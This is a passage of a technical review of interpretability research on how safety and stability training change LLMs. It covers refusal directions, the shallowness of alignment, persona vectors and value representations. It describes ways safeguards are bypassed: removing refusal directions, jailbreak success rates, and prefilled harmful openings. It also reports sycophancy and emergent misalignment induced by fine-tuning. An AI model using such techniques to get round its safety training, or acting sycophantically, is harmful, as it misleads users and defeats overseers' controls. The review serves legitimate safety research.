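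The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues estimated refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested them on 100 of each. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as an apology. The refusal direction from the Llama base model had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both trained models. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

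| Model tested | Direction used | Harmless requests refused, direction added | Harmful requests refused, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | none | 1 | 21 |
| | its own | 59 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B supervised | none | 1 | 99 |
| | its own | 100 | 79 |
| | base | 85 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | none | 0 | 98 |
| | its own | 100 | 1 |
| | supervised | 98 | 36 |
| | base | 8 | 95 |
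| Gemma-2-9B chat | none | 2 | 98 |
| | its own | 75 | 0 |
| | base | 9 | 87 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | none | 3 | 85 |
| | its own | 68 | 4 |
| | base | 27 | 13 |

In the Llama and Gemma chat models, the base direction has almost no effect, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The other rows are less clear. The supervised Llama model refused 85% of harmless requests when given the base direction, although the cosine between that direction and the model's own was very low. As in the toy case above, a direction far from the model's own still triggered the behavior. Removing the base direction from this model changed nothing, but removing the model's own direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%, so the removal test is not very informative there. In the small Qwen model, removing the base direction worked almost as well as removing the model's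 own, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that neither base direction transfers.

The supervised model is Llama's base version fine-tuned on a public dataset called Tülu 3, whereas Meta trained the chat model from the same base with its own data. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised model is unusually prone to refuse, and that the chat model's preference training may have reduced this tendency. Comparing the two models cannot show that preference training had this effect, because the chat model was not trained from the supervised one. Their refusal directions are nevertheless partly interchangeable, and the supervised model's direction works well in the chat model. This would be surprising if each training effort had built its refusal mechanism from nothing.

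Part of the low cosine may also come from differences in token position. For each checkpoint, the researchers picked the layer and token position where the direction worked best, and all three Llama directions came from the same layer but from different positions in the prompt. Position can't explain everything, since the two Gemma directions came from the same layer and position and the base direction still failed.

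Transfer from the chat model to the base model works better. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, in which a chat model's refusal direction also produced refusals in its base model. So the base model's later layers could already turn that direction into a refusal before any safety training. *SafeEvo* similarly found working refusal circuits in base models. Training may have taught the model when to activate this mechanism, but that leaves open why the direction measured in the base model transfers so poorly.

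### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A likely answer is that subtracting harmless prompts from harmful ones captures both harmfulness and refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from its own refusal. In a chat model that refuses nearly every harmful request, the two representations appear together, so the subtraction contains both. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the same subtraction there must mostly have picked up harmfulness, along with any other differences between the two sets of prompts.

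If so, the measured direction would rotate during training even if the model's representation of harm never changed. This remains a conjecture because Du and colleagues did not separate refusal from harmfulness, but a better set of prompts could test it. Comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers holds harmfulness roughly constant and isolates refusal. Comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answers isolates harmfulness. A researcher could then check separately whether each direction persists through training.

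Separate encoding also suggests a more precise version of the surface account. Training could leave the recognition of harm unchanged and strengthen its connection to refusal. A jailbreak would then weaken that connection while the model still represented the request as harmful. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), cited by Du and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in preference training against toxic language. The training left in place the vectors that promote toxic text, and the model learned many small offsets that steer around them.

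A model's underlying dispositions can change even when its recognition of harmful requests does not. A model that represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway lacks the disposition that matters, which is to refuse. On this view, the disposition lies largely in the connection between recognition and action, so changing that connection changes the disposition, though the change may be fragile. For stability training, the equivalent test would measure separately whether a model registers that a user is pushing it and whether it gives way, because a projection that rises on pushy prompts could reflect either.

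### Supervised, reasoning and preference training compared

Nguyen and colleagues compared three training methods, which might differ in how deeply they change a model. They applied each method separately to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added a written chain of reasoning that justifies the decision to answer or refuse. The third method was ORPO, a form of preference optimization.

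They tested the models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that look dangerous. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
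| | supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | preference | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | preference | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | none (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | preference | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

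Preference training stopped the most attacks in every comparison, although its lead over reasoning on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error for Qwen. A summary in the paper's appendix attributes the largest reduction to reasoning, but these figures don't support that. After supervised training, models were the worst at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The Llama model refused ten times as many harmless prompts as before and still let almost half of the WildJailbreak prompts through.

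ORPO requires rejected responses as well as preferred ones, so the researchers trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts drawn from the safety dataset, although they present the data as matched across methods. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from this difference in data.

**Geometry.** All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from one another's. In all three models, the supervised and preference directions stayed closer to each other than either was to the reasoning direction. In the middle layers of Gemma, all three converged again, and then the cosine similarity between the supervised and preference directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the supervised and preference directions converged, and in Llama, none of the directions converged much. After supervised or preference training, the normalized length of the direction peaked in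 the middle to later layers of Llama and Qwen, but after reasoning training, it rose gradually through the network.

Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning installs a different kind of refusal computation, but the difference may have a simpler source. The Gemma and Qwen models trained on reasoning write out their deliberation before they answer, so at the end of the prompt they are about to start reasoning, whereas the other models are about to refuse or comply. We would expect a direction measured on the prompt to look different for that reason alone. The researchers also did not test any direction in another checkpoint, so although the directions differ by cosine, it is unknown whether they function differently.

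**Location.** To find which parts of a model produce refusals, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching between harmful and harmless prompts. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the difference between the model's scores for its most likely refusal token and its most likely compliance token. The effect of copying in one layer from the other run is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}},$$

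which is 1 if the patch reproduces the other run's behavior completely and 0 if it does nothing. The strongest effects came from late layers in every model. Below the level of layers, the results depended on both the training and the model. In the supervised Llama model, the largest effect came from one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), which worked against refusal. After reasoning training, one late feed-forward block, or MLP, dominated instead, with an effect of 0.90. In Gemma, supervised and preference training spread the effect fairly evenly over many components, and reasoning concentrated it in a few MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated whatever the training.

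These maps vary in reliability. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components stayed almost the same in Gemma's reasoning model (a rank correlation of 0.93) but changed considerably in the supervised model (0.45) and the preference model (0.39). Such changes would be expected if many components contribute about equally, so "spread out" may be an accurate description even if any statement about which component ranks first is not. The study also did not repeat training with different seeds. Even at inference, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint.

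Nguyen and colleagues then steered each model by adding its refusal direction at two sets of layers. They associate the first set, where the normalized direction was longest, with recognizing harm, and the second, where patching had the largest effect, with carrying out the refusal. Steering at the recognition layers worked better. In Gemma's reasoning model, it lowered the success rate of attacks from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering at the execution layers lowered it from 38.0% to 32.8%. The unsteered rates differ because the steering code alters the model slightly even at zero strength, so gaps of two points mean little.

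Steering also reduced accuracy more in some models than in others. Gemma's accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions hardly changed, but the supervised Llama model's fell from 35.5% to zero at a strength that barely affected Gemma's. The refusal direction in Llama evidently overlaps with much that isn't refusal. In the supervised Qwen model, the attack success rate fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 59.0% to 30.0%. Steering a single attention head didn't solve the problem. Llama's output collapsed into one repeated word, and in Gemma the rest of the network seemed to compensate.

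From these results, the researchers draw three requirements for safe alignment: refusal should be distributed over many components, steering toward safety should leave general ability intact, and small local edits should be able to correct safety behavior. None of the nine trained models met all three, which the researchers call a trilemma.

That word implies that the requirements inherently conflict, which results from nine models cannot establish. The paper also faults reasoning training for the cost of generating longer answers and preference training for over-refusal, but neither objection concerns the three requirements as stated. Gemma's reasoning model came closest to meeting all three. It responded strongly to steering, kept its general knowledge and refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts. But its refusals depended on a few MLPs, the steering that worked was a large edit covering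 five whole layers, and the model still let 38.6% of the WildJailbreak attacks through. Nguyen and colleagues leave training on both reasoning and preference data to future work.

### A few tokens deep

The surface account has another source of support, which concerns a model's output probabilities. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions one token at a time. The usual measure of the gap at position $i$ of the response is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

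$$D_i = \sum_y p_i(y)\,\log\frac{p_i(y)}{q_i(y)},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the trained and the base model give to each possible next token $y$ after the same preceding text. Suppose the trained model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. If we lump all other openings together, the divergence is about 2.0. If the two models agree exactly on the next token, it is zero.

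Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was concentrated almost entirely in the first few tokens. Once a response had begun in a compliant way, the trained model continued much as the base model would have. This is consistent with a refusal direction that forms by the end of the prompt, since in both cases the model decides early whether to refuse and does not revisit the decision. Other kinds of training may change more than the opening. Qi and colleagues proposed deepening alignment by training on examples in which a response starts badly and then recovers. There is also no particular reason for methods that act on the prompt's activations, such as activation consistency training, to affect only the opening words.

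In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) made use of the early decision by prompting a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label, either "comply" or "refuse", and only then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when the label in the last turn of a conversation was correct for that conversation. On five sets of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The prompt alone raised it to 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively. Over-refusal also increased, with XSTest refusals rising from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen.

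Ma and colleagues tested whether training had only taught the models to choose the right label, in which case overwriting the label should make them unsafe again. On 104 held-out attacks, they replaced each model's deliberation with a standard one that ended in a label they chose. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models completely safe, so their replies already depended on the label before training, as part of ordinary instruction-following. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained models stayed far safer, so training had changed their replies as well as their choice of label. One of the trained Llama models was about as safe as when it chose its own label.

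This is good evidence against the idea that safety training changes only the start of the model's output. It is weaker evidence of a deep change, because the model still chooses the first words of its reply after the forced label, so a trained habit of opening with a refusal could produce the same result. Also, although the reward depended only on the label, the training applied to every token of the final turn, including the reply, and this may have trained the replies directly. Repeating the forced-label test on Ma and colleagues' variant, which trains only the tokens before the reply, would help separate these explanations.

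A further test measured whether safety extended past the opening words. It left the decision to refuse intact but had the model continue from the beginning of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a handful of these supplied tokens. Training made the Llama model considerably more robust, and its safety declined slowly as the supplied text grew longer. The same training helped Qwen only marginally, and with longer openings the trained and untrained Qwen models were about equally unsafe. Despite this difference, the trained Llama and Qwen models had about the same ordinary safety scores. Ma and colleagues examined only outputs, so it isn't known what differs inside the two models.

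### Changes on safe prompts

*MENTIS* argues that preference training does more than add a refusal filter, based on torsion, a measure of how much a model's internal directions rotate from one layer to the next. In four model pairs of 7 to 8 billion parameters, preference training changed torsion 1.4 to 1.75 times as much on safe prompts as on unsafe ones. The change was 0.0059 on safe prompts and 0.0042 on unsafe ones for OLMo-2, and 0.0078 and 0.0045 for Mistral.

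These changes are all small, less than 1% of a baseline torsion of about 0.97 to 0.99. They are well above numerical noise, since comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001. But that comparison does not show how much torsion would change after the same amount of training on harmless preferences, which is the control that matters here.

The choice of checkpoints may explain most of the apparent conflict with the evidence from refusal directions. *MENTIS* compares instruction-tuned models with versions that then received preference training. Any refusal mechanism that formed during instruction tuning is present in both, so it doesn't appear as a difference between them. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the supervised Llama model already refused 99% of harmful requests, so preference training could teach it little more about refusing. We would therefore expect small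 changes on unsafe prompts and larger ones on safe prompts, where answers could still become more helpful. The paper offers a related explanation, that unsafe prompts trigger fairly uniform refusals while safe ones require more varied behavior.

On this reading, *MENTIS* shows that preference training does more than adjust refusals, which few would dispute, but not whether the refusals themselves are shallow. It also gives only a rough idea of which layers to study next. The largest change was around layer 14 in Mistral, 20 in Llama and 29 or 30 in the other two models, but in Llama the peak layer varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 13 layers, in a 32-layer network. Patching those layers between the two checkpoints, on both safe and unsafe prompts, would show whether the rotation affects what the models do.

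## Comparing persona and value vectors before and after training

Stability training also targets traits such as honesty under pressure, which are harder to count than refusals because they vary in degree and appear across a whole response. Researchers can use the difference-in-means method to extract a persona vector for such a trait before and after training, then compare the two vectors and the position of the model's activations along them. Most studies of this kind examine ordinary post-training or deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

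### Extracting a persona vector

The procedure Anthropic published in 2025 needs only a trait and a plain-language description of it. The steps below use sycophancy as the example and take their quantities from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the procedure.

1. The researcher describes the trait, for instance as telling people what they want to hear even when it is false.
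2. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, and writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear. Five pairs and 20 questions make 100 combinations.
3. The model under study answers each question under both instructions.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence. The researcher keeps only answers that score above 50 on both.
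5. The researcher computes the difference in means over the remaining answers, which gives one vector per layer.
6. The researcher adds each layer's vector in turn while the model answers new questions, and keeps the layer where steering changes the trait most.

The best layer depends on the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) steered the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination (making up facts).

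Without the judge, an answer in which the model failed to act as a flatterer would count as an example of flattery. Human raters agreed with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' judge in 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired an answer scored below 20 with one scored above 70, so agreement could be much lower near the cutoff of 50.

The steering check also needs controls, because any large change to the activations might alter behavior. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random directions of the same length and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. Neither raised the trait, and the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large.

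Flattering and honest answers differ in both wording and character, so a persona vector may partly encode wording. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this problem by generating each answer once and running the model on it twice, with one system prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and another that presents the same speaker as careful. The answer's tokens are identical in both runs, so the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker.

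### How far fine-tuning moves a model along the vector

To test whether persona vectors track changes from training, Anthropic fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on datasets that induce unwanted traits. Some datasets had no obvious connection to character, but training on wrong answers to math problems, for example, still produced malice, sycophancy and hallucination. Across the fine-tuned models, changes in a trait correlated strongly with shifts in the model's activations along that trait's vector.

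The vectors also predicted these changes before any training took place. For each training prompt $x_i$, the researchers compared the dataset's response $y_i$ with the response $\hat y_i$ that the original model gives. The average gap along the vector is the projection difference,

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $a$ is the mean activation over the response. If the dataset's answers project at 6 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own at 2, the difference is 4, and training should make the model more sycophantic. The prediction also worked on real conversations. Anthropic selected the samples with the highest projection differences from a public collection of a million chats, and training on them induced more of the trait than training on random samples. The result held after a language model had filtered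 out samples that openly showed the trait.

A vector from the original model can predict the effects of training, which would be unlikely if training built a new representation of the trait, so this evidence favors the reweighting account. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how a change in weights could act through an existing representation. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream, and if that vector lies along an existing persona direction, it activates paths already present in later layers.

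Flattering text projects further along the sycophancy vector whatever caused the flattery, so the correlation after training is weaker evidence than the forecast unless the researchers measure both models on identical text. Stability training also pushes the other way, toward less of a trait the model may already show only slightly, and the relationship may be weaker in that range.

### A lower projection or a rotated direction

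Suppose the sycophancy vector before stability training is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the average activation on a fixed set of pushy prompts is (5, 5). The projection of the activation onto the vector is (15 + 20)/5 = 7. Two training runs, A and B, change the model in different ways. After each run, the researcher records the average activation again and extracts a new vector.

| | Average activation | Vector extracted from this model | Projection on original vector | Projection on its own vector |
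|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (5, 5) | (3, 4) | 7 | 7 |
| After run A | (3.8, 3.4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| After run B | (7, 1) | (4.8, 1.4) | 5 | 7 |

A researcher who kept using the original vector would see the same improvement in both runs. In run A, the sycophancy direction is unchanged and the model has moved back along it, as the reweighting account predicts. In run B, the direction has turned by about 37 degrees, and the model is as far along its new sycophancy vector as it was along the old one. The transfer test used for refusal directions would show which of the two vectors causes the trained model to flatter users.

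The cosine similarity between the two vectors in run B is 0.8. This could reflect a real rotation, but published comparisons suggest that it could also arise without any change in the model's character.

| What differs between the two vectors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The judge model that filters the answers | about 0.93 or higher |
| The random seed of the fine-tuning run | 0.75 to 0.84 |
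| The format of the text used for extraction | below 0.5 |

The seed figures come from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which re-estimated one direction after four fine-tuning runs on insecure code. The other figures come from Moskvoretskii and colleagues. A researcher therefore needs to use the same extraction prompts for both models and run the harmless control several times, to measure how much the vector changes direction even after harmless training.

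### Adding the trait during training

Anthropic's preventative steering tests more directly whether training works through the old vector. Researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning on data that would induce the trait. In the version *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes, steering applies to every token at one layer and stops when training ends.

Preventative steering pushes a model toward a trait such as sycophancy during training so that the weights change less in that direction. Suppose that fitting the data requires an activation 3 units further along the sycophancy vector. If steering supplies all 3, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the model returns to its starting point when the steering stops. If steering supplies only 2, the weights change to supply the remaining unit. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. Preventative steering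 had little or no effect on the models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, unlike steering against the trait after training, which also reversed the changes.

By the same reasoning, steering away from a trait during training should strengthen the trait, because the weights must compensate for the steering. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this kind of steering raised broad misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition with only one seed.

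Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering on three open models and also measured refusals. Fine-tuning without steering raised the unwanted traits to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained at the strongest steering and how the success rate of HarmBench attacks changed.

| Model | Trait | Trait left at strongest steering (%) | Attack success, no steering (%) | Attack success, strongest steering (%) |
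|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| | hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| | hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| | hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Steering with the hallucination vector barely reduced hallucination in Llama but cut successful attacks by almost two thirds. Most of the improvement in refusals came at low steering strengths, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. The hallucination vector evidently overlaps with something that affects refusal. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers weakened refusals, and that the steering mostly counteracted this effect. For sycophancy, the effects were small and differed in direction across the safety benchmarks. Steering hardly changed general knowledge,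 so a capability test would not have detected any of these effects. Each number comes from a single run.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports another unplanned effect of steering with a persona vector during training, which raised accuracy on a question-answering task from 40.7% to 48.9%, averaged over five runs. The paper suggests that steering may limit overfitting. Preventative steering can therefore change what a model learns through some route other than the trait the vector is named for, so its success is imperfect evidence that training would otherwise have used that vector.

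### Blocking the direction during and after training

Nadaf ran a more controlled test in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a persona subspace (a small set of directions) instead of a single vector. Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted the difference between a reckless and a careful speaker in four domains, including code and sports. The subspaces for the four domains overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout the same training lowered the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of equal size gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

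This is strong evidence that harmful training used a representation that already existed. However, the model without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice, and its score for following the trained behavior fell from 0.902 to 0. Removing the subspace may therefore have stopped the model from playing any bad character. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a post-trained model, so the experiment does not show whether the subspace formed in pretraining.

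Removing the subspace only after harmful training cut misalignment by 36% (95% interval, 17% to 52%). The harmful behavior may have depended on the subspace less once learned than during learning, or removing the subspace from a finished model may be a weaker intervention. Likewise, if removing an old persona vector barely affects a stability-trained model, that result alone doesn't show that training bypassed the vector.

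Editing the weights didn't help either. Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream, then added the persona direction to the edited model's activations. This made the edited model misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the direction again, about 97% of it lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

### Persona vectors through pretraining

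If stability training draws on existing personas, those personas must form before it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens. They studied four traits: evil (a wish to harm people), sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

A base model does not reliably follow a system prompt, so the researchers had it continue a text. The text described a character called Alex, as malicious or as kind, for instance, and ended with the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. To steer models whose activations differ greatly in size, they scaled the vector to the typical activation length $\mu_\ell$ at that layer:

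$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the value used for three of the traits, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation, which is a strong intervention.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The vectors may form earlier, because the method can find them only once the model can write coherent text that expresses the trait. Traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect at about 12 billion tokens, whereas humor was barely steerable by the end of pretraining.

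The vectors kept changing after they appeared. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, and most of the change in direction happened early. What they captured also changed. In the text used to extract the evil vector, cruelty for its own sake became more common and sycophancy that avoids confronting a problem less common.

The researchers then added vectors from pretraining to the finished chat model and to versions from three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Vectors from very early checkpoints still steered the finished model, and vectors from later checkpoints steered it more strongly.

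Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much steering raised each trait at each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this effect only for impoliteness, which fits the polite tone of its training examples. The effect rose for evil, sycophancy and humor, which they attribute to instruction-tuned models being easier to work with. For evil and sycophancy, the effect fell only after DPO, and reinforcement learning added little. They call this suppression of the persona, but the measurement shows only that DPO made the model harder to push toward the trait, which is close to the aim of stability training.

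Many of these findings also held in Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already had usable vectors, and these still steered the chat version. Post-training suppressed the traits less than in OLMo, except that evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat model. The decline in evasive sycophancy seen in OLMo did not recur.

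### Does post-training elicit personas or install them?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits personas formed during pretraining rather than installing new ones. The controls support part of this conclusion. Random and shuffled vectors had no effect, so an early vector must carry information about its trait, and the finished model must still respond to it. Truthfulness directions similarly carried over from base to chat models.

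Steering the finished model with a pretraining vector does not show that the model normally uses that direction. The researchers extracted the evil vector from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector increased evil in all three kinds of text. An early vector could therefore work on the finished model because it partly overlaps with a direction that post-training created. A better test would be to remove the pretraining vector from the finished model and see whether the model's remaining sycophancy disappears. Doing the same with a vector extracted from the finished model would give a benchmark.

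Steering strength also matters, because the researchers chose new values for the chat models. In Apertus, they raised $c$ from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness. The chat model may tolerate stronger steering before its text becomes incoherent. It may also need stronger steering because its later layers respond less to the direction, which would be a change in how the model uses a representation, as the restructuring account describes. The larger values of $c$ could also explain some of the weaker suppression in Apertus.

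To extract the sycophancy vector, the researchers contrasted a people-pleaser with an Alex who changes his mind when persuaded, but never because someone seems annoyed. Stability training aims for the same disposition. So a base model can already write a character with that disposition, and the opposite end of the sycophancy vector should point toward him. But the researchers steered only toward sycophancy. Steering the finished model in the other direction and then putting it under pressure would show whether pretraining had supplied a usable form of steadiness.

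The evidence supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. Directions that can evoke common traits exist very early in pretraining, and post-training doesn't erase them. It is still unclear how much of the finished assistant's character depends on those directions.

### Predicting how values spread

A persona vector describes a tendency, such as flattery. A value also has to guide what a model does when that value conflicts with others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether value vectors can predict what happens when a developer trains a model on only one value. They started with 211 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and kept 66 that were concrete, testable and distinct from one another. They had enough preference data to train on 49 of these.

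For each of the 49, they fine-tuned four open base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, toward that value alone. One method was DPO with 4,000 preference pairs, and the other was supervised training on synthetic examples. They then tested every trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and a language model scored how well its actions matched each value. If a model scores $a$ on some value before training and $a'$ afterwards, the generalization score is

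$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.8. This closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so $G$ is 0.5. If the score instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it loses half of its starting value, so $G$ is −0.5. The scores form a matrix with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested ones.

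Liu and colleagues tried to predict the matrix of generalization scores from the model's state before any value training. They represented each value as a vector, computed the cosine similarity of each pair, and correlated the similarities with the scores. The best methods based on activations, which include persona vectors, reached a rank correlation of 0.45, while comparing the values' written descriptions gave almost no correlation (0.05). The best possible prediction from similarities would reach only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

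So two values that sound alike in a developer's document may be only weakly related inside the model, and training on one can unexpectedly strengthen or weaken another. The internal relations between values before training partly determine what training does, as the reweighting account suggests, but a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. How the values appear in behavior also contributes to the prediction, since embeddings of example responses, made without access to the model's activations, did much better than embeddings of descriptions.

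Liu and colleagues extracted the vectors from the models before value training but not again afterwards, so their study predicts changes in behavior but does not test whether the representations changed. They found that the pattern of similarities among the 66 values was much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84.

To connect these vectors to stability, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values and measured each set's coherence, the average cosine similarity between its values' vectors. To test robustness, they inserted into the conversation a reply, seemingly from the model, that violated the trained values, followed by a generic user message. A robust model returns to its values in the next reply. Models trained on more coherent sets were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43, even after adjusting for how well each model followed its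 values to begin with. Coherence computed from written descriptions of the values did not predict robustness (0.12, which could easily be chance).

With 64 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The reason for the link is also unclear, since six closely related values may reinforce one another or may amount to six times as much training on nearly the same thing. Either would make a developer's choice of values part of stability training. A test that holds the total amount of relevant training data constant could separate the two explanations. The result also covers only one kind of pressure, an inserted bad reply, and not a user who argues or pleads.

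### Reading which value takes priority

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) examines whether activations show which of two conflicting values a model's response will favor. Che and Wu wrote requests that set values against each other, such as helpfulness against harmlessness in a request for instructions on removing a wasp nest without professional help. A system prompt stated which value should come first. A language model judge then scored how well each response preserved each value, and Che and Wu used the difference between the scores as the outcome.

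They gave each of ten values a number, its loading $\lambda_i$, on one axis shared by all conflicts. If $z$ is the activation's standardized position on that axis, the predicted margin between values $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,z.$$

A positive margin favors value $i$. Suppose the loadings are 0.5 for harmlessness, 0.4 for privacy and −0.4 for helpfulness, and a request puts the model at $z = 2$. The margin for harmlessness over helpfulness is 1.8, which gives a clear prediction. The margin for harmlessness over privacy is only 0.2, so that prediction is less clear.

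To find the axis, Che and Wu fitted a direction for each pair of values they had data on and took what these directions had most in common. They then gave each value a loading, chosen so that the differences between loadings reproduced the fitted directions. This let them make predictions for a pair with no labeled examples, as long as each of its values appeared in other pairs. Across five instruction-tuned models, the average AUROC on such pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. AUROC is the chance that the readout ranks a random violation of the stated priority above a random response that respects it, so guessing would score 0.5.

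With labeled examples of the target pair, the readout had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.88 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A classifier that saw only the text reached about 0.7. The signal remained when the prompt stated no priority. Che and Wu then moved the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to either end of directions built without labels from the target pair. The average difference in judged outcome was 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions. So the axis can influence decisions, although the model may not normally use it to make them.

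The predictions were strongest for conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. The single axis seems mostly to separate giving users what they ask for from protecting something else. Removing the refusal direction left most of the predictive signal in place, so the axis captures more than refusal. It is a promising readout for stability training, where the usual conflict is between pleasing the user and keeping to a standard.

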